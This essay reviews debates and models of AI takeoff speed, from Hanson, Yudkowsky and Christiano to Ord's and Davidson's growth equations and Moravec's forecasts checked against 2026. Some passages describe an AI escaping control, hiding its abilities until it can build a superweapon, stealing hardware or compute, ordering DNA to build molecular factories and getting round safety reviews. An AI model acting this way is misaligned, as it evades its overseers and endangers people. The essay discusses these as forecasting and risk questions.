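Hanson was not convinced that AIs had more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. He thought one competitor could pull far ahead more easily if success depended on a few crucial design choices. Information leaks and shared standards would make this harder, as would firms buying parts and services from one another, because suppliers would then share in the winner's profits. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread their gains more widely than earlier transitions because information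 had come to leak much more easily, and he expected this to continue.

The two men were partly answering different questions. Leaks and trade make it harder for one project to take over the world, but they can make the whole economy grow faster because more people can use each discovery. Hanson expected very fast growth, and wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that machine intelligence could bring a more dramatic break than farming or industry had. Yudkowsky's paper reports Hanson's forecast of a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, leaving people very little time to adjust even if no single company was in charge.

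Engelbart's failure is good evidence that clever tools alone don't produce a runaway lead, but weaker evidence about machines that can replace the engineers, because he had no such machines. In Yudkowsky's example of a sudden takeoff, an AI rewrites its own software, buys or steals more hardware, and becomes smart enough to predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Since he wrote this, AlphaFold, a specialised program without general intelligence, has greatly improved the prediction of protein structures, so at least one step in the story did not require superhuman intelligence.

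### Why a weaker version usually comes first

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be computer copies of scanned human brains. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain scanning, so his version of the gradual case now looks less relevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, Paul Christiano took up the gradual case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, and then debated it with Yudkowsky in blog posts and online chats, mostly in late 2021.

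Christiano argued that if someone can build an impressive machine today, someone could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would still be extremely useful, so it would change the world first. For example, he expects AI that makes the economy grow by 50 per cent a year to arrive before AI that makes it grow by 100 per cent. He thinks the gap is likely to be years, not months or decades.

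The history of technology mostly supports him, and *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* looks at why there are exceptions. Guns were worse than crossbows at first and improved through many small inventions. Powered flight arrived abruptly, partly because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in a row, and partly because there are few intermediate steps between a glider and an aeroplane. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly because a chain reaction needs several conditions to be met at once, and a bomb that fails to meet one of them is mostly useless.

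AI is no longer a neglected field, so flight is a poor comparison. An abrupt arrival would require intelligence to be more like a chain reaction, with parts that do little until the last one is in place. Yudkowsky thinks it may well be like that. He pointed out that the Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of one that couldn't. Likewise, he said, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin used 95 per cent of its ideas and handled 10 per cent as many transactions.

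He also argued that even smooth progress might not show up in the economy. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but an AI that escapes control does not need their approval. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon. If it hides its progress for a year, people see slow growth and then a catastrophe.

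The independent researcher Gwern added that language models have improved fairly steadily at predicting the next word in a standard set of texts, but nobody knew in advance which score would bring which ability. A small improvement in score might turn a useless model into a dangerous one. Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast gradual change in jobs, revenue or any benchmark already in use, and that Yudkowsky should propose other measures if he thought those were the wrong ones.

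I think Christiano has the better of this exchange as far as testing goes, since his forecasts can turn out wrong.

Yudkowsky's warning still matters to anyone relying on those forecasts, because a smooth curve in revenue or test scores doesn't show the point at which an AI could do serious harm. The two men struggled to agree on a test because both expected steady growth for some time. They eventually bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, with Yudkowsky thinking an early win slightly more likely than his opponent did.

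### From apes to people

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for a jump is human evolution. As brains grew over hundreds of millions of years, animals became somewhat better at remembering and learning. Then one line of apes developed language, mathematics and eventually spaceships. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and people. The second increase led to our control of the world, though the first had made little difference to it. Yudkowsky suspects that general intelligence has a threshold, and that a machine could cross it after an ordinary-looking increase in size.

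Yudkowsky also used the fossil record to argue against diminishing returns. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. He admitted that this summary was "incredibly oversimplified".

Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for science or technology. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at inventing things, but evolution would not have favoured those changes until inventing things helped the animals have more offspring. Astral Codex Ten compares this with a company that makes excellent products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does, sales leap from almost nothing to millions. AI companies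 constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find the simple changes early, leaving no similar leap for later.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution had not selected people for science either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could build nuclear power plants. He argued that generality can therefore arrive as a side effect, and that a company can't plan for it in stages. He granted that developers were now aiming for general ability directly, and that this should change how progress unfolds. But he saw no reason to be confident that this approach would produce a machine with most of a person's abilities well before one with all of them.

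Christiano's reply weakens the analogy considerably, because it attributes the jump to something AI development lacks. The analogy is also a poor guide to time. Astral Codex Ten scales the 500 million years since complex animals appeared to the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years from our common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans become about one year, and the last 10,000 years, which contain all of farming and science, become about half a day. But people lived through those 10,000 years at ordinary speed, and most of their new power came from knowledge that many generations built up and shared, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

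### When machines are only mediocre at improving themselves

Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. Before an AI is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that helps a little. AI research should therefore speed up gradually, starting long before machines can do it alone.

Yudkowsky objected that a slight change in the strength of feedback can abruptly change its effect, as in a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies away if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, and keeps growing if it leads to slightly more. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reactor's output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after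 28 minutes.

The chain reaction in Fermi's uranium pile grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication factor, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Fermi knew this and pulled out the control rod in small steps. Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium. He thought an AI might become mediocre at improving itself only a month, or even an hour, before it became great at it.

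The comparison is weak in one respect, because a reactor below the threshold goes out, while people keep AI research going even when machines contribute little. Any help from machines speeds up work already under way. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about laboratories where interns do much of the work and a brilliant professor solves the problems they can't. If machines can do the interns' work before they can do the professor's, research should accelerate before it runs by itself. A sudden jump would require machines to go from being nearly useless as interns to doing the professor's work almost at once. Yudkowsky has not shown that this is likely, but a gradual start doesn't rule out a very fast finish.

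### Where Moravec agrees with each side

Moravec accepted the central idea of Good's argument. His 1999 equations and a 2008 slogan of Yudkowsky's rest on the same thought, that it would be odd for computing to keep growing at its old exponential rate once the improving computers were doing the research. Moravec tried to moderate the runaway growth in his equations by making computing power respond less and less strongly to new knowledge, and was surprised at how weak the response could be before it disappeared.

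Unlike Yudkowsky and McCarthy, Moravec thought that hardware was the main limit on machine intelligence. If good software appears soon after the hardware for it becomes affordable, little spare hardware builds up, so a final insight cannot cause a sudden jump in intelligence. His forecast of gradual progress therefore depends on software keeping up with hardware. If software falls ten years behind, his price trend produces the thousandfold overhang that makes a sudden takeoff more likely.

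Moravec's view on the need for many contributors was close to Hanson's, even though the two had argued about computing power in 1998. He had learned this from his own work. According to *you robot* (2005), a profile of Moravec, the US military research agency DARPA gave him $970,000 for a robot vision system, and after three and a half years he had a working demonstration that proved the principle but was not a product. Engelbart had also had a brilliant demonstration with no industry behind it. Moravec said robot evolution "has to be driven forward by a lot of trial and error", and that only an industry of competing companies could provide enough of it.

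Moravec's plan for four generations of robots also fits Christiano's argument, because each generation is a weaker version of the next. But Christiano does not share Moravec's timescale of decades. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an interview in which he said that people who work on AI safety roughly agree that progress will already have exploded by the time machines reach human level. They disagree mainly about how much the world will have changed before then.

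Moravec and Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons from evolution. Moravec saw a long series of useful minds from reptiles to people, and Yudkowsky saw a sudden leap at the end. Their figures conflict less than their conclusions. If a human brain has four times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, and the computing power required grows in proportion, the step from one to the other takes two doublings. At the rates Moravec considered, that is between two and four years. A planner who followed his price chart could therefore watch machines improve steadily for decades and still have only a few years between a machine with an ape's mind and one with a person's.

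Trial and error might slow the machines down after that, but it would slow a program that improves other programs less than a robot that has to learn its way around real kitchens, which needs time, customers and spare parts. The program can run most of its trials inside a computer.

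## When self-improvement runs away and when it does not

Researchers often model self-improvement with a single equation. Let *A* be the ability of the best AI on some numerical scale. The speed at which *A* grows then depends on how large *A* already is:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

The left side is the gain per year. The constant *k* sets the general pace, and the exponent *r* sets how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. At *r* = 1, doubling the ability doubles the yearly gain, so *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises, and if *r* is above 1, it increases.

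Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 a year.

| Exponent | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 4 |
| *r* = 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 7.39 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | 16 | no finite value |

In the bottom row, ability quadruples in two years, then in one year, then in six months. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so the times (2 + 1 + ½ + …) add up to four years, by which point ability has passed every finite number.

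Nobody expects *A* to become infinite in a real machine. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats the infinite value as a sign that something outside the equation must start to govern growth before then. The equation can still describe most of the rise. If superintelligence means a hundredfold rise in *A*, it arrives after 3.6 years with *r* = 1.5, after 9.2 years with *r* = 1 and after 36 years with *r* = 0.5.

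A low exponent doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff. If *k* were 5 instead of 0.5, all these times would be ten times shorter, and even the slowest case would take only 3.6 years. Ord warns that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of ordinary progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

### Why harder research lowers the exponent

The exponent combines two opposing effects, which economists had studied long before anyone applied them to AI. In a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, technology *A* improves at a rate that depends on the number of researchers, *L*, and on how advanced the technology already is:

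d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. With a fixed number of researchers, growth is slower than exponential because the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to the growing number of people working on it.

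AI could supply that growth by itself. If machines do all the research, the number of researchers is the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and a more efficient program means more researchers on the same chips. Ord shows that, with computing power fixed, the exponent becomes:

*r* = 1 + λ − β

If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and growth runs away. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster, so that β is 0.9, *r* falls to 0.8. The machines still do all the research and still improve, but each gain in ability speeds up research less than the growing difficulty slows it down.

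Yudkowsky sketches, without endorsing, an extreme case in which the return on thinking is only the logarithm of the work put in. A million units of work would then yield an improvement of about 14 units. Adding those 14 to the million and trying again would still yield only about 14, and the process would stall.

The efficiency version of the model describes a growing number of researchers, which Ord points out is a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as a rough lower bound, since a developer could also put some of the effort into making the machines smarter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency gains, which let the same chips do more of the work AI can already do, from capability gains, which shrink the share of research tasks that only people can do.

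The difference between making AI more efficient and making it more capable matters because research tasks depend on one another. Suppose people must do 10 per cent of the work and no amount of the other 90 per cent can replace it. Even if AI does its share instantly and the whole staff moves to the remaining tasks, research speeds up at most tenfold. Greater efficiency can't raise that limit, but AI can raise it by becoming capable of some of the tasks that people still do.

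### How long one round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system benefited from each discovery immediately. In practice, people or machines must design, train and test a successor before it can do any research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

If each generation doubles ability, the growth over time depends on how long each generation takes. When every generation takes a year, ability grows by a factor of 32 in five years. When the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the times 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to two years, so infinitely many generations fit into that period.

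Ord proves that ability can pass every limit in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The gains must also add up to more than any limit, but they don't have to grow. If every generation takes the same time, ability stays finite at any finite time, however large the gains. For example, if each generation takes a year and adds the square of its ability, *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous equation with the same rule (*r* = 2 and *k* = 1) reaches infinity after one year, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

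Still, a three-millionfold gain in five years is hardly gradual. If every generation takes the same amount of time, the gain can't become infinite in a finite time, but the speed of the takeoff depends on how long each generation takes.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving the main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. The quickest self-improvement loops change only a small part of the system, so the possible gains soon run out.

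If no generation in the halving example can take less than three months, the third generation reaches that floor, and from then on ability doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold annual gain. With a floor of one week, ability would double 52 times a year and reach any plausible physical limit long before the year was over.

On this view, an intelligence explosion might begin at the exponential pace of human research, accelerate while machines shorten each round of improvement, settle into much faster exponential growth, and then level off. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

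### What to measure, and for how long

The shape of the curve also depends on the scale for *A*. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds. AI progress can therefore be accelerating on one reasonable scale but not on another.

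If a quantity rises to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the test for a runaway gives the same result for both. The result can change when one scale has a maximum and the other doesn't. A program that gets 90 per cent of its tasks right fails about once in ten tasks. At 99 per cent it fails about once in a hundred, and at 100 per cent the average run between failures is infinite. A chart of the average run would therefore rise to infinity when the program became perfectly reliable at one kind of task.

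Ord applies this to the time horizon, a popular measure from the evaluation group METR that describes the computer tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people. The horizon could become infinite while the AI still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new experience.

Even with a good scale, a few years of data cannot settle whether growth will run away. After one year, the three curves in the first table stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78, and nobody measures intelligence precisely enough to be sure which is which. Two equations from Moravec's 2003 note show how long such a likeness can last:

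d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*)

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*)²

Both start at *x* = 1. After 0.2 units of time, the first has reached 1.25 and the second 1.28. After 1 unit, the first has reached 5.6 and the second is infinite. The first keeps growing faster than any exponential but never reaches a singularity.

Ord similarly warns that a rising growth rate does not always lead to a singularity. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent one month and 20 per cent the next, and the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. The measure never reaches a singularity, although the first few months look like the start of one. The growth would still be sudden, since by Ord's formula for this pattern the measure would be about 1,300 times its starting value after a year.

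A runaway depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has seen. Research may get harder just beyond the measured range, or generation times may stop falling. A population can follow a runaway curve for centuries and then leave it. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give rough figures of 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for successive doublings of the human population since the year 0. The last doubling ended around 2000, and a quarter of a century later the population is still far from doubling again.

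AI companies have begun to measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Those measurements are evidence about the present value of *r*, which could change.

### The 2023 and 2025 takeoff models

In 2023, Tom Davidson built a model to estimate the length of a takeoff from computing power, research and investment. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its software. The main inputs are the effective compute needed for AI that can do every job, the smaller amount needed for AI that can do a fifth of them, and how fast spending grows and chips and software improve. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it adds to chip research, software research and the economy that pays for both.

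The model's central estimate of about three years between those two levels depended heavily on the gap in effective compute between them. Davidson's best guess was that doing every job would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would cross that gap in four years, and help from AI would shorten that time. At the same growth rate, a hundredfold gap would take two years and a millionfold gap would take six. Nobody had measured the gap directly, because no AI could yet do a fifth of all jobs.

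In 2025 Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, asked the narrower question of whether each advance will come faster than the last once AI has fully automated AI research. They were particularly interested in an explosion driven by software alone, which could happen without any new chip factories.

The key input for Davidson and colleagues is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort put into it doubles. They also call this number *r*, but it differs from the exponent in the growth equation. In Jones's terms, this returns ratio is λ divided by β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4, while the exponent is 1.2. Both pass 1 where λ equals β.

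The evidence for software comes mostly from efficiency gains. The estimated ratio is about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a common method of optimisation. Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted such figures for gains in capability and for limited computing, and estimated a ratio of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

That range covers almost any takeoff. At a ratio of 0.5, each doubling of software takes four times as much total research as the one before. The machines doing the research are only twice as productive, so each doubling takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes two months and the ratio stays constant, the same arithmetic gives the time for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement.

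| Returns ratio | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 170 years |
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer | 4 years |
| 1 | equally long | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 12.6 months |
| 2 | 29 per cent shorter | 6.6 months |

Near the middle of the table, the starting speed matters nearly as much as the ratio. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings at a ratio of 1.2 would take more than three years, which is longer than they would take at a ratio of 1 with the faster start. Davidson and Houlden therefore combined the ratio with guesses about the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. They thought a software explosion had about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten.

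Davidson and colleagues give software alone about a 50 per cent chance of accelerating, chip design 65 per cent, chip production 80 per cent, and all three together about 90 per cent. These odds leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow down. For chip design, Davidson's 2023 work suggested a ratio of about 5 from recent history. The later note lowers this to about 4 after several corrections, and describes its methods as rough.

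A loop that is more likely to accelerate may still be slower over the period that matters. Suppose chip production has a ratio of 2, but its first doubling takes two years because factories have to be built. Ten doublings then take 6.6 years. Software with a ratio of 0.8 and a first doubling of two months completes ten doublings in four years, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. The odds of acceleration are therefore a poor guide to the speed of a takeoff unless one also knows how long each round takes. Sarma and colleagues want independent institutions to test takeoff models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are tested, including by comparing their predictions with what happens.

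### Experiments, factories and permission

The software model depends on machines turning extra thinking into extra progress. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about whether they can when they counted computing power in two different ways. If thinking can replace experiments, the exponent in the growth equation stays at 1 + λ − β. If every advance needs tests at the scale of the largest models, a fixed supply of chips keeps research effort constant however many AI researchers there are, so the exponent falls back to 1 − β and there is no runaway. Whitfill and Wu hope to settle the question with randomised trials instead of company accounts.

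More chips would relieve that shortage, but building new factories to make them would lengthen the time between rounds of self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares gains that need no new factories to the prompt neutrons in a reactor. Waiting for factories could slow an AI's growth, as delayed neutrons slowed the reaction in Fermi's pile, without changing how much each round yields.

Physical work also limits research outside computing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as a mixture of thinking, *C*, and physical labour and equipment, *P*:

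effort = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

The 0.7 is the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If thinking rises a thousandfold and the laboratories stay the same, effort rises only about 126-fold. This can stop a runaway. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the exponent was 1.2, but if only seven tenths of the effort responds to better AI, it becomes 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.99.

The 0.7 is probably too high for this purpose, because technicians' wages pay for manual work as well as thinking. The formula also assumes that a shortage of equipment can never stop progress completely, which may be wrong in a field like chemistry, where researchers need a laboratory. The same source predicts that AI will eventually speed up the building of equipment too, which it calls an industrial explosion, and that would raise *P* along with *C*.

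Human approval also limits how quickly new generations can be released. Suppose a new system takes 90 days to develop, including 30 for a safety review. Even if machines cut the other 60 days to almost nothing, a company could release only about twelve generations a year. Unlike the time it takes a crystal to grow, this limit lasts only as long as people choose to keep the review.

Yudkowsky points out that a pile of uranium doesn't push its control rod back out, whereas a capable AI, or the company running it, will look for ways around whatever slows it down. It may replace a large experiment with several small ones, buy scarce chips from a rival or steal computing time. Past data may therefore exaggerate how much a bottleneck will limit progress. But getting around one bottleneck can simply expose the next, and a single unavoidable bottleneck is enough to keep the generation time long.

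### Easy tasks and uncertain ones

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, extends the problem of physical trials into a general argument against a fast takeoff. He argues that intelligence gives a large advantage only when most ideas are wrong, but in that case someone has to test them, and intelligence doesn't make a test run faster.

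He illustrated this with a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries among many possible ones. Some discoveries become available only after others. An agent's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available idea instead of choosing at random. This probability is 0.1 for a "regular" agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. Every test takes the same amount of time, regardless of which agent runs it.

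When the agents already knew 70 per cent of what there was to learn and Luuk added no useless ideas, the regular agent finished in 22 steps and the superintelligent one in 12, which made it 1.8 times as fast. When he added three useless ideas for every real one, the regular agent needed 98 steps and the superintelligent one 13, which made it 7.5 times as fast. The gap grew because the regular agent wasted more tests, not because the superintelligent one got faster.

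Luuk calls this the fast-takeoff dilemma. Superintelligence adds little on easy tasks, and although it has a large advantage on uncertain ones, the tests that remain still take just as long. In a slower version with physical experiments, where each test took 100 units of time, even the superintelligent agent needed 979 units to finish.

The simulation separates being much faster than a rival from being fast in absolute terms, which people often confuse. But neither half of the dilemma rules out a fast takeoff. If the tasks are easy, everyone finishes quickly, including the machine. If they are uncertain, the superintelligent agent still needs only 13 tests, which take 13 hours at an hour each or more than a year at a month each. How fast the takeoff is then depends on the length of a test, and Luuk grants that tests can be very quick in purely digital work. Much of AI research is digital,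 so his argument applies better to new drugs or factories than to software that improves software.

The limit on the advantage comes largely from Luuk's choice of numbers. An agent can't pick the best idea more than 100 per cent of the time, so no mind can be more than ten times as good as one that picks it 10 per cent of the time. If ordinary researchers pick it only 1 per cent of the time, the limit rises to a hundred times. Luuk also ran weaker agents, and the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times as fast as one that chose almost entirely at random.

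The agents in Luuk's model also never become more intelligent, since their probability of picking the best idea stays at 0.1 or 0.9 throughout the run. Luuk argues that unlocking new discoveries captures self-improvement "in miniature", because each gateway discovery opens up others. But with intelligence fixed, the model can't show whether self-improvement would lead to an intelligence explosion.

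The fixed length of a test matters even more. Luuk calls it his strongest structural assumption, and he accepts that better instruments could make later experiments much faster. In the physical version, the superintelligent agent needed the time of about ten tests, or roughly 1,000 units. If each success halved the length of the next test, ten tests would take about 200 units. If each success cut it by 10 per cent, they would take about 650. Both are again cases of shrinking generation times, which his simulation excludes by fixing the length of a test.

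Some tests probably won't get much faster. Luuk points out that clinical trials take years and some side effects take decades to appear, and running a thousand trials at once doesn't shorten any of them. His definition of a fast takeoff is stricter than most, allowing at most a couple of weeks. He expects important breakthroughs to take months or years, but a takeoff that took only months would still be sudden for any government that had to respond to it.

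The simulation supports his point about permission more strongly. Adding ten approval gates to the digital version, each taking 20 times as long as an ordinary test, raised the regular agent's total from 90 steps to 146 and the superintelligent agent's from under 11 to almost 52. The faster agent slows down proportionally more because it otherwise spends so little time waiting. This result depends on the simulation's assumption that the agent can't get round the gates.

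### What would bend Moravec's line

Moravec's price trend, with computing power doubling every year, corresponds to *r* = 1 and *k* = 0.69. In the 1999 note, Moravec attributed the steady doubling to a constant number of people making independent advances, whose gains multiply. For example, if one discovery halves the work in a calculation and another doubles what the same circuits can do, together they give a fourfold gain.

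That account gave human researchers too much credit. Ord notes that chip progress has required ever more labour and money, which suggests that a constant number of researchers would have produced slower-than-exponential progress. Machines that took over the research would first have to offset this growing difficulty. If the extra machine labour exactly balanced it, with λ equal to β, *r* would be 1 and Moravec's line would stay straight on his chart, though it might be much steeper.

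The line would bend upwards only if better machines added more to research than the growing difficulty took away. The programmer Hal Finney, who had worked through similar equations, doubted that they would. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a mailing-list exchange from late 1999, he argued that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns diminish and large numbers of computers and people are hard to coordinate. Another participant complained that such equations reinvented fifty years of economic research on growth.

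More money would bring lasting acceleration only if investment grew as the machines improved, either because they earned more or because they built the factories for their successors.

Shorter generations could speed up Moravec's schedule even if the gain per generation were no larger. His robots improve about thirtyfold every ten years until the fourth generation starts designing its successors in 2040. If the fifth generation then took five years and each later one took half as long as the last, the total would be ten years (5 + 2½ + 1¼ + …), so infinitely many generations would fit in before 2050.

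Robots would need some minimum time for trials in real kitchens and factories. Even if that minimum were a year, four new generations would arrive before 2050, and the last would have about 800,000 times the computing power of the fourth-generation robots. At the old pace, only one new generation would arrive in that time, with thirty times their computing power.

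## How the forecasts compare with the record to 2026

By December 2026, enough of Moravec's dates have passed to compare his forecasts with events, but readers disagree about what he predicted. Some say he predicted human-level AI by 2010, others by 2030 or 2040. All three years appear in his writing, each in a different forecast.

The 2010 date comes from *Mind Children*. Moravec then estimated that the human brain performs 10 trillion operations per second. He expected $10 million supercomputers to reach that speed before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. The book's phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" also belongs to a forecast about computing power, though some readers take it as a date for thinking machines. In half a century, he expected robots to reason "astonishingly better" than people, but to see and move only about as well.

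| Published | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations per second for $10 million | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion operations per second for $1,000 | by 2030 |
| 1988 | robots with human intelligence are common | by 2038 |
| 1998 | the largest supercomputers pass 100 trillion | about 2008 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion for about $1,000 | 2020s |
| 1999 | first universal robots | 2010 |
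| 1999 | robots with human intellectual abilities | 2040 |

Moravec's forecast of human-level machines is the one for about 2040, because he tied progress to what ordinary researchers could afford. Some people read his date as 2010 because, if ability follows computing power, someone willing to spend $10 million on a single machine might have built a human-level AI by then. But Moravec wrote in 1998 that nobody would use such a machine to imitate a person.

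### The price of computing and the price of an ability

Moravec's most accurate forecasts were about hardware. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, became the first supercomputer to sustain a quadrillion calculations per second, ten times his later estimate of the brain's computing power. No human-level AI followed, which Moravec had expected. Anyone who thought, like McCarthy, that the field was short of ideas would have expected the same.

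Cheap hardware is also close to Moravec's schedule. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 105 trillion arithmetic operations per second by Nvidia's specifications. If one operation counts as one instruction, the card slightly exceeds Moravec's estimate for the brain, at twice the price he forecast and five years before his date. This comparison makes his forecast look somewhat more accurate than it was, because the card needs a computer around it and reaches that speed only on work that splits into many similar pieces.

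But he got the rate of improvement wrong, because the yearly doubling of the 1990s did not last. The card gives about 170,000 times as much computing per dollar as the 500-MIPS, $1,600 laptop in his 1999 article, or one doubling every 18 months. The Foresight Institute quotes a later version of his estimate, which says personal computers of 2008 are "just about a match" for a brain of 0.1 gram. By his own conversion, that is less than 7,000 MIPS, about thirteen times the laptop's speed. Nine yearly doublings would have made them 512 times as fast as the laptop. Graphics chips later made up much of the shortfall.

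According to Grace (2015), by 2009 Moravec had lengthened his estimate to another 20 to 30 years, or 2029 to 2039. This is later than the 2020s, which his 1998 paper gave, but matches the "30 or 40 years" he allowed in 1999.

His chart tracks the price of raw computing, but the price of a given ability has fallen much faster. For the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

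A 13-fold fall in a year is 3.7 halvings, compared with the one halving a year that Moravec reported for computing in the 1990s. Roodman and Bye say the fall is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing, which implies that computing halved in price about every 19 months. By those figures, cheaper hardware explains only about one halving in six. Much of the rest must come from better software and from competition between sellers, who can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year at first and less than fivefold a year two years later.

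This weakens the claim that ability depends mostly on computing power. Once someone has reached a level of ability, better software can reduce the computing power needed to match it, even without new chips. Reaching that level for the first time may still take enormous machines, so the claim could hold for the most capable systems even if it fails for the rest.

The 13-fold figure also depends on which prices are counted. Epoch tracks the lowest price for reaching a given score, whereas Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracks prices across the market, using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusting for quality with benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or slightly more than half each year, which is close to Moravec's rate for hardware. The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because newer models generate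 many more words of reasoning on each one. Zhu's index is also fragile, since leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training moved it by 0.49 log points a year.

Moravec's model also held spending constant, but companies greatly increased it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts spending on computing and infrastructure at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. This rise of about ninetyfold amounts to six and a half doublings, equal to six and a half years of progress in Moravec's model, in addition to any progress from falling prices over the same period.

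### Reasoning before housework

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was hard, perhaps impossible, to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract thought.

Moravec's paradox has held up better than his schedule. In the schedule, machines progress through animal-like stages of ability, and reasoning comes last because it depends on good perception. Language models bypassed those stages by learning from text. They could answer PhD-level science questions for a fraction of a cent when, by Moravec's account, his robot vacuum cleaner had only just reached the standard he expected in the 1980s.

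Robots are well behind Moravec's schedule. He expected the first universal robots by 2010. They would be as big as people and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Nobody was selling such a machine in 2010, and he expected later generations to build on it.

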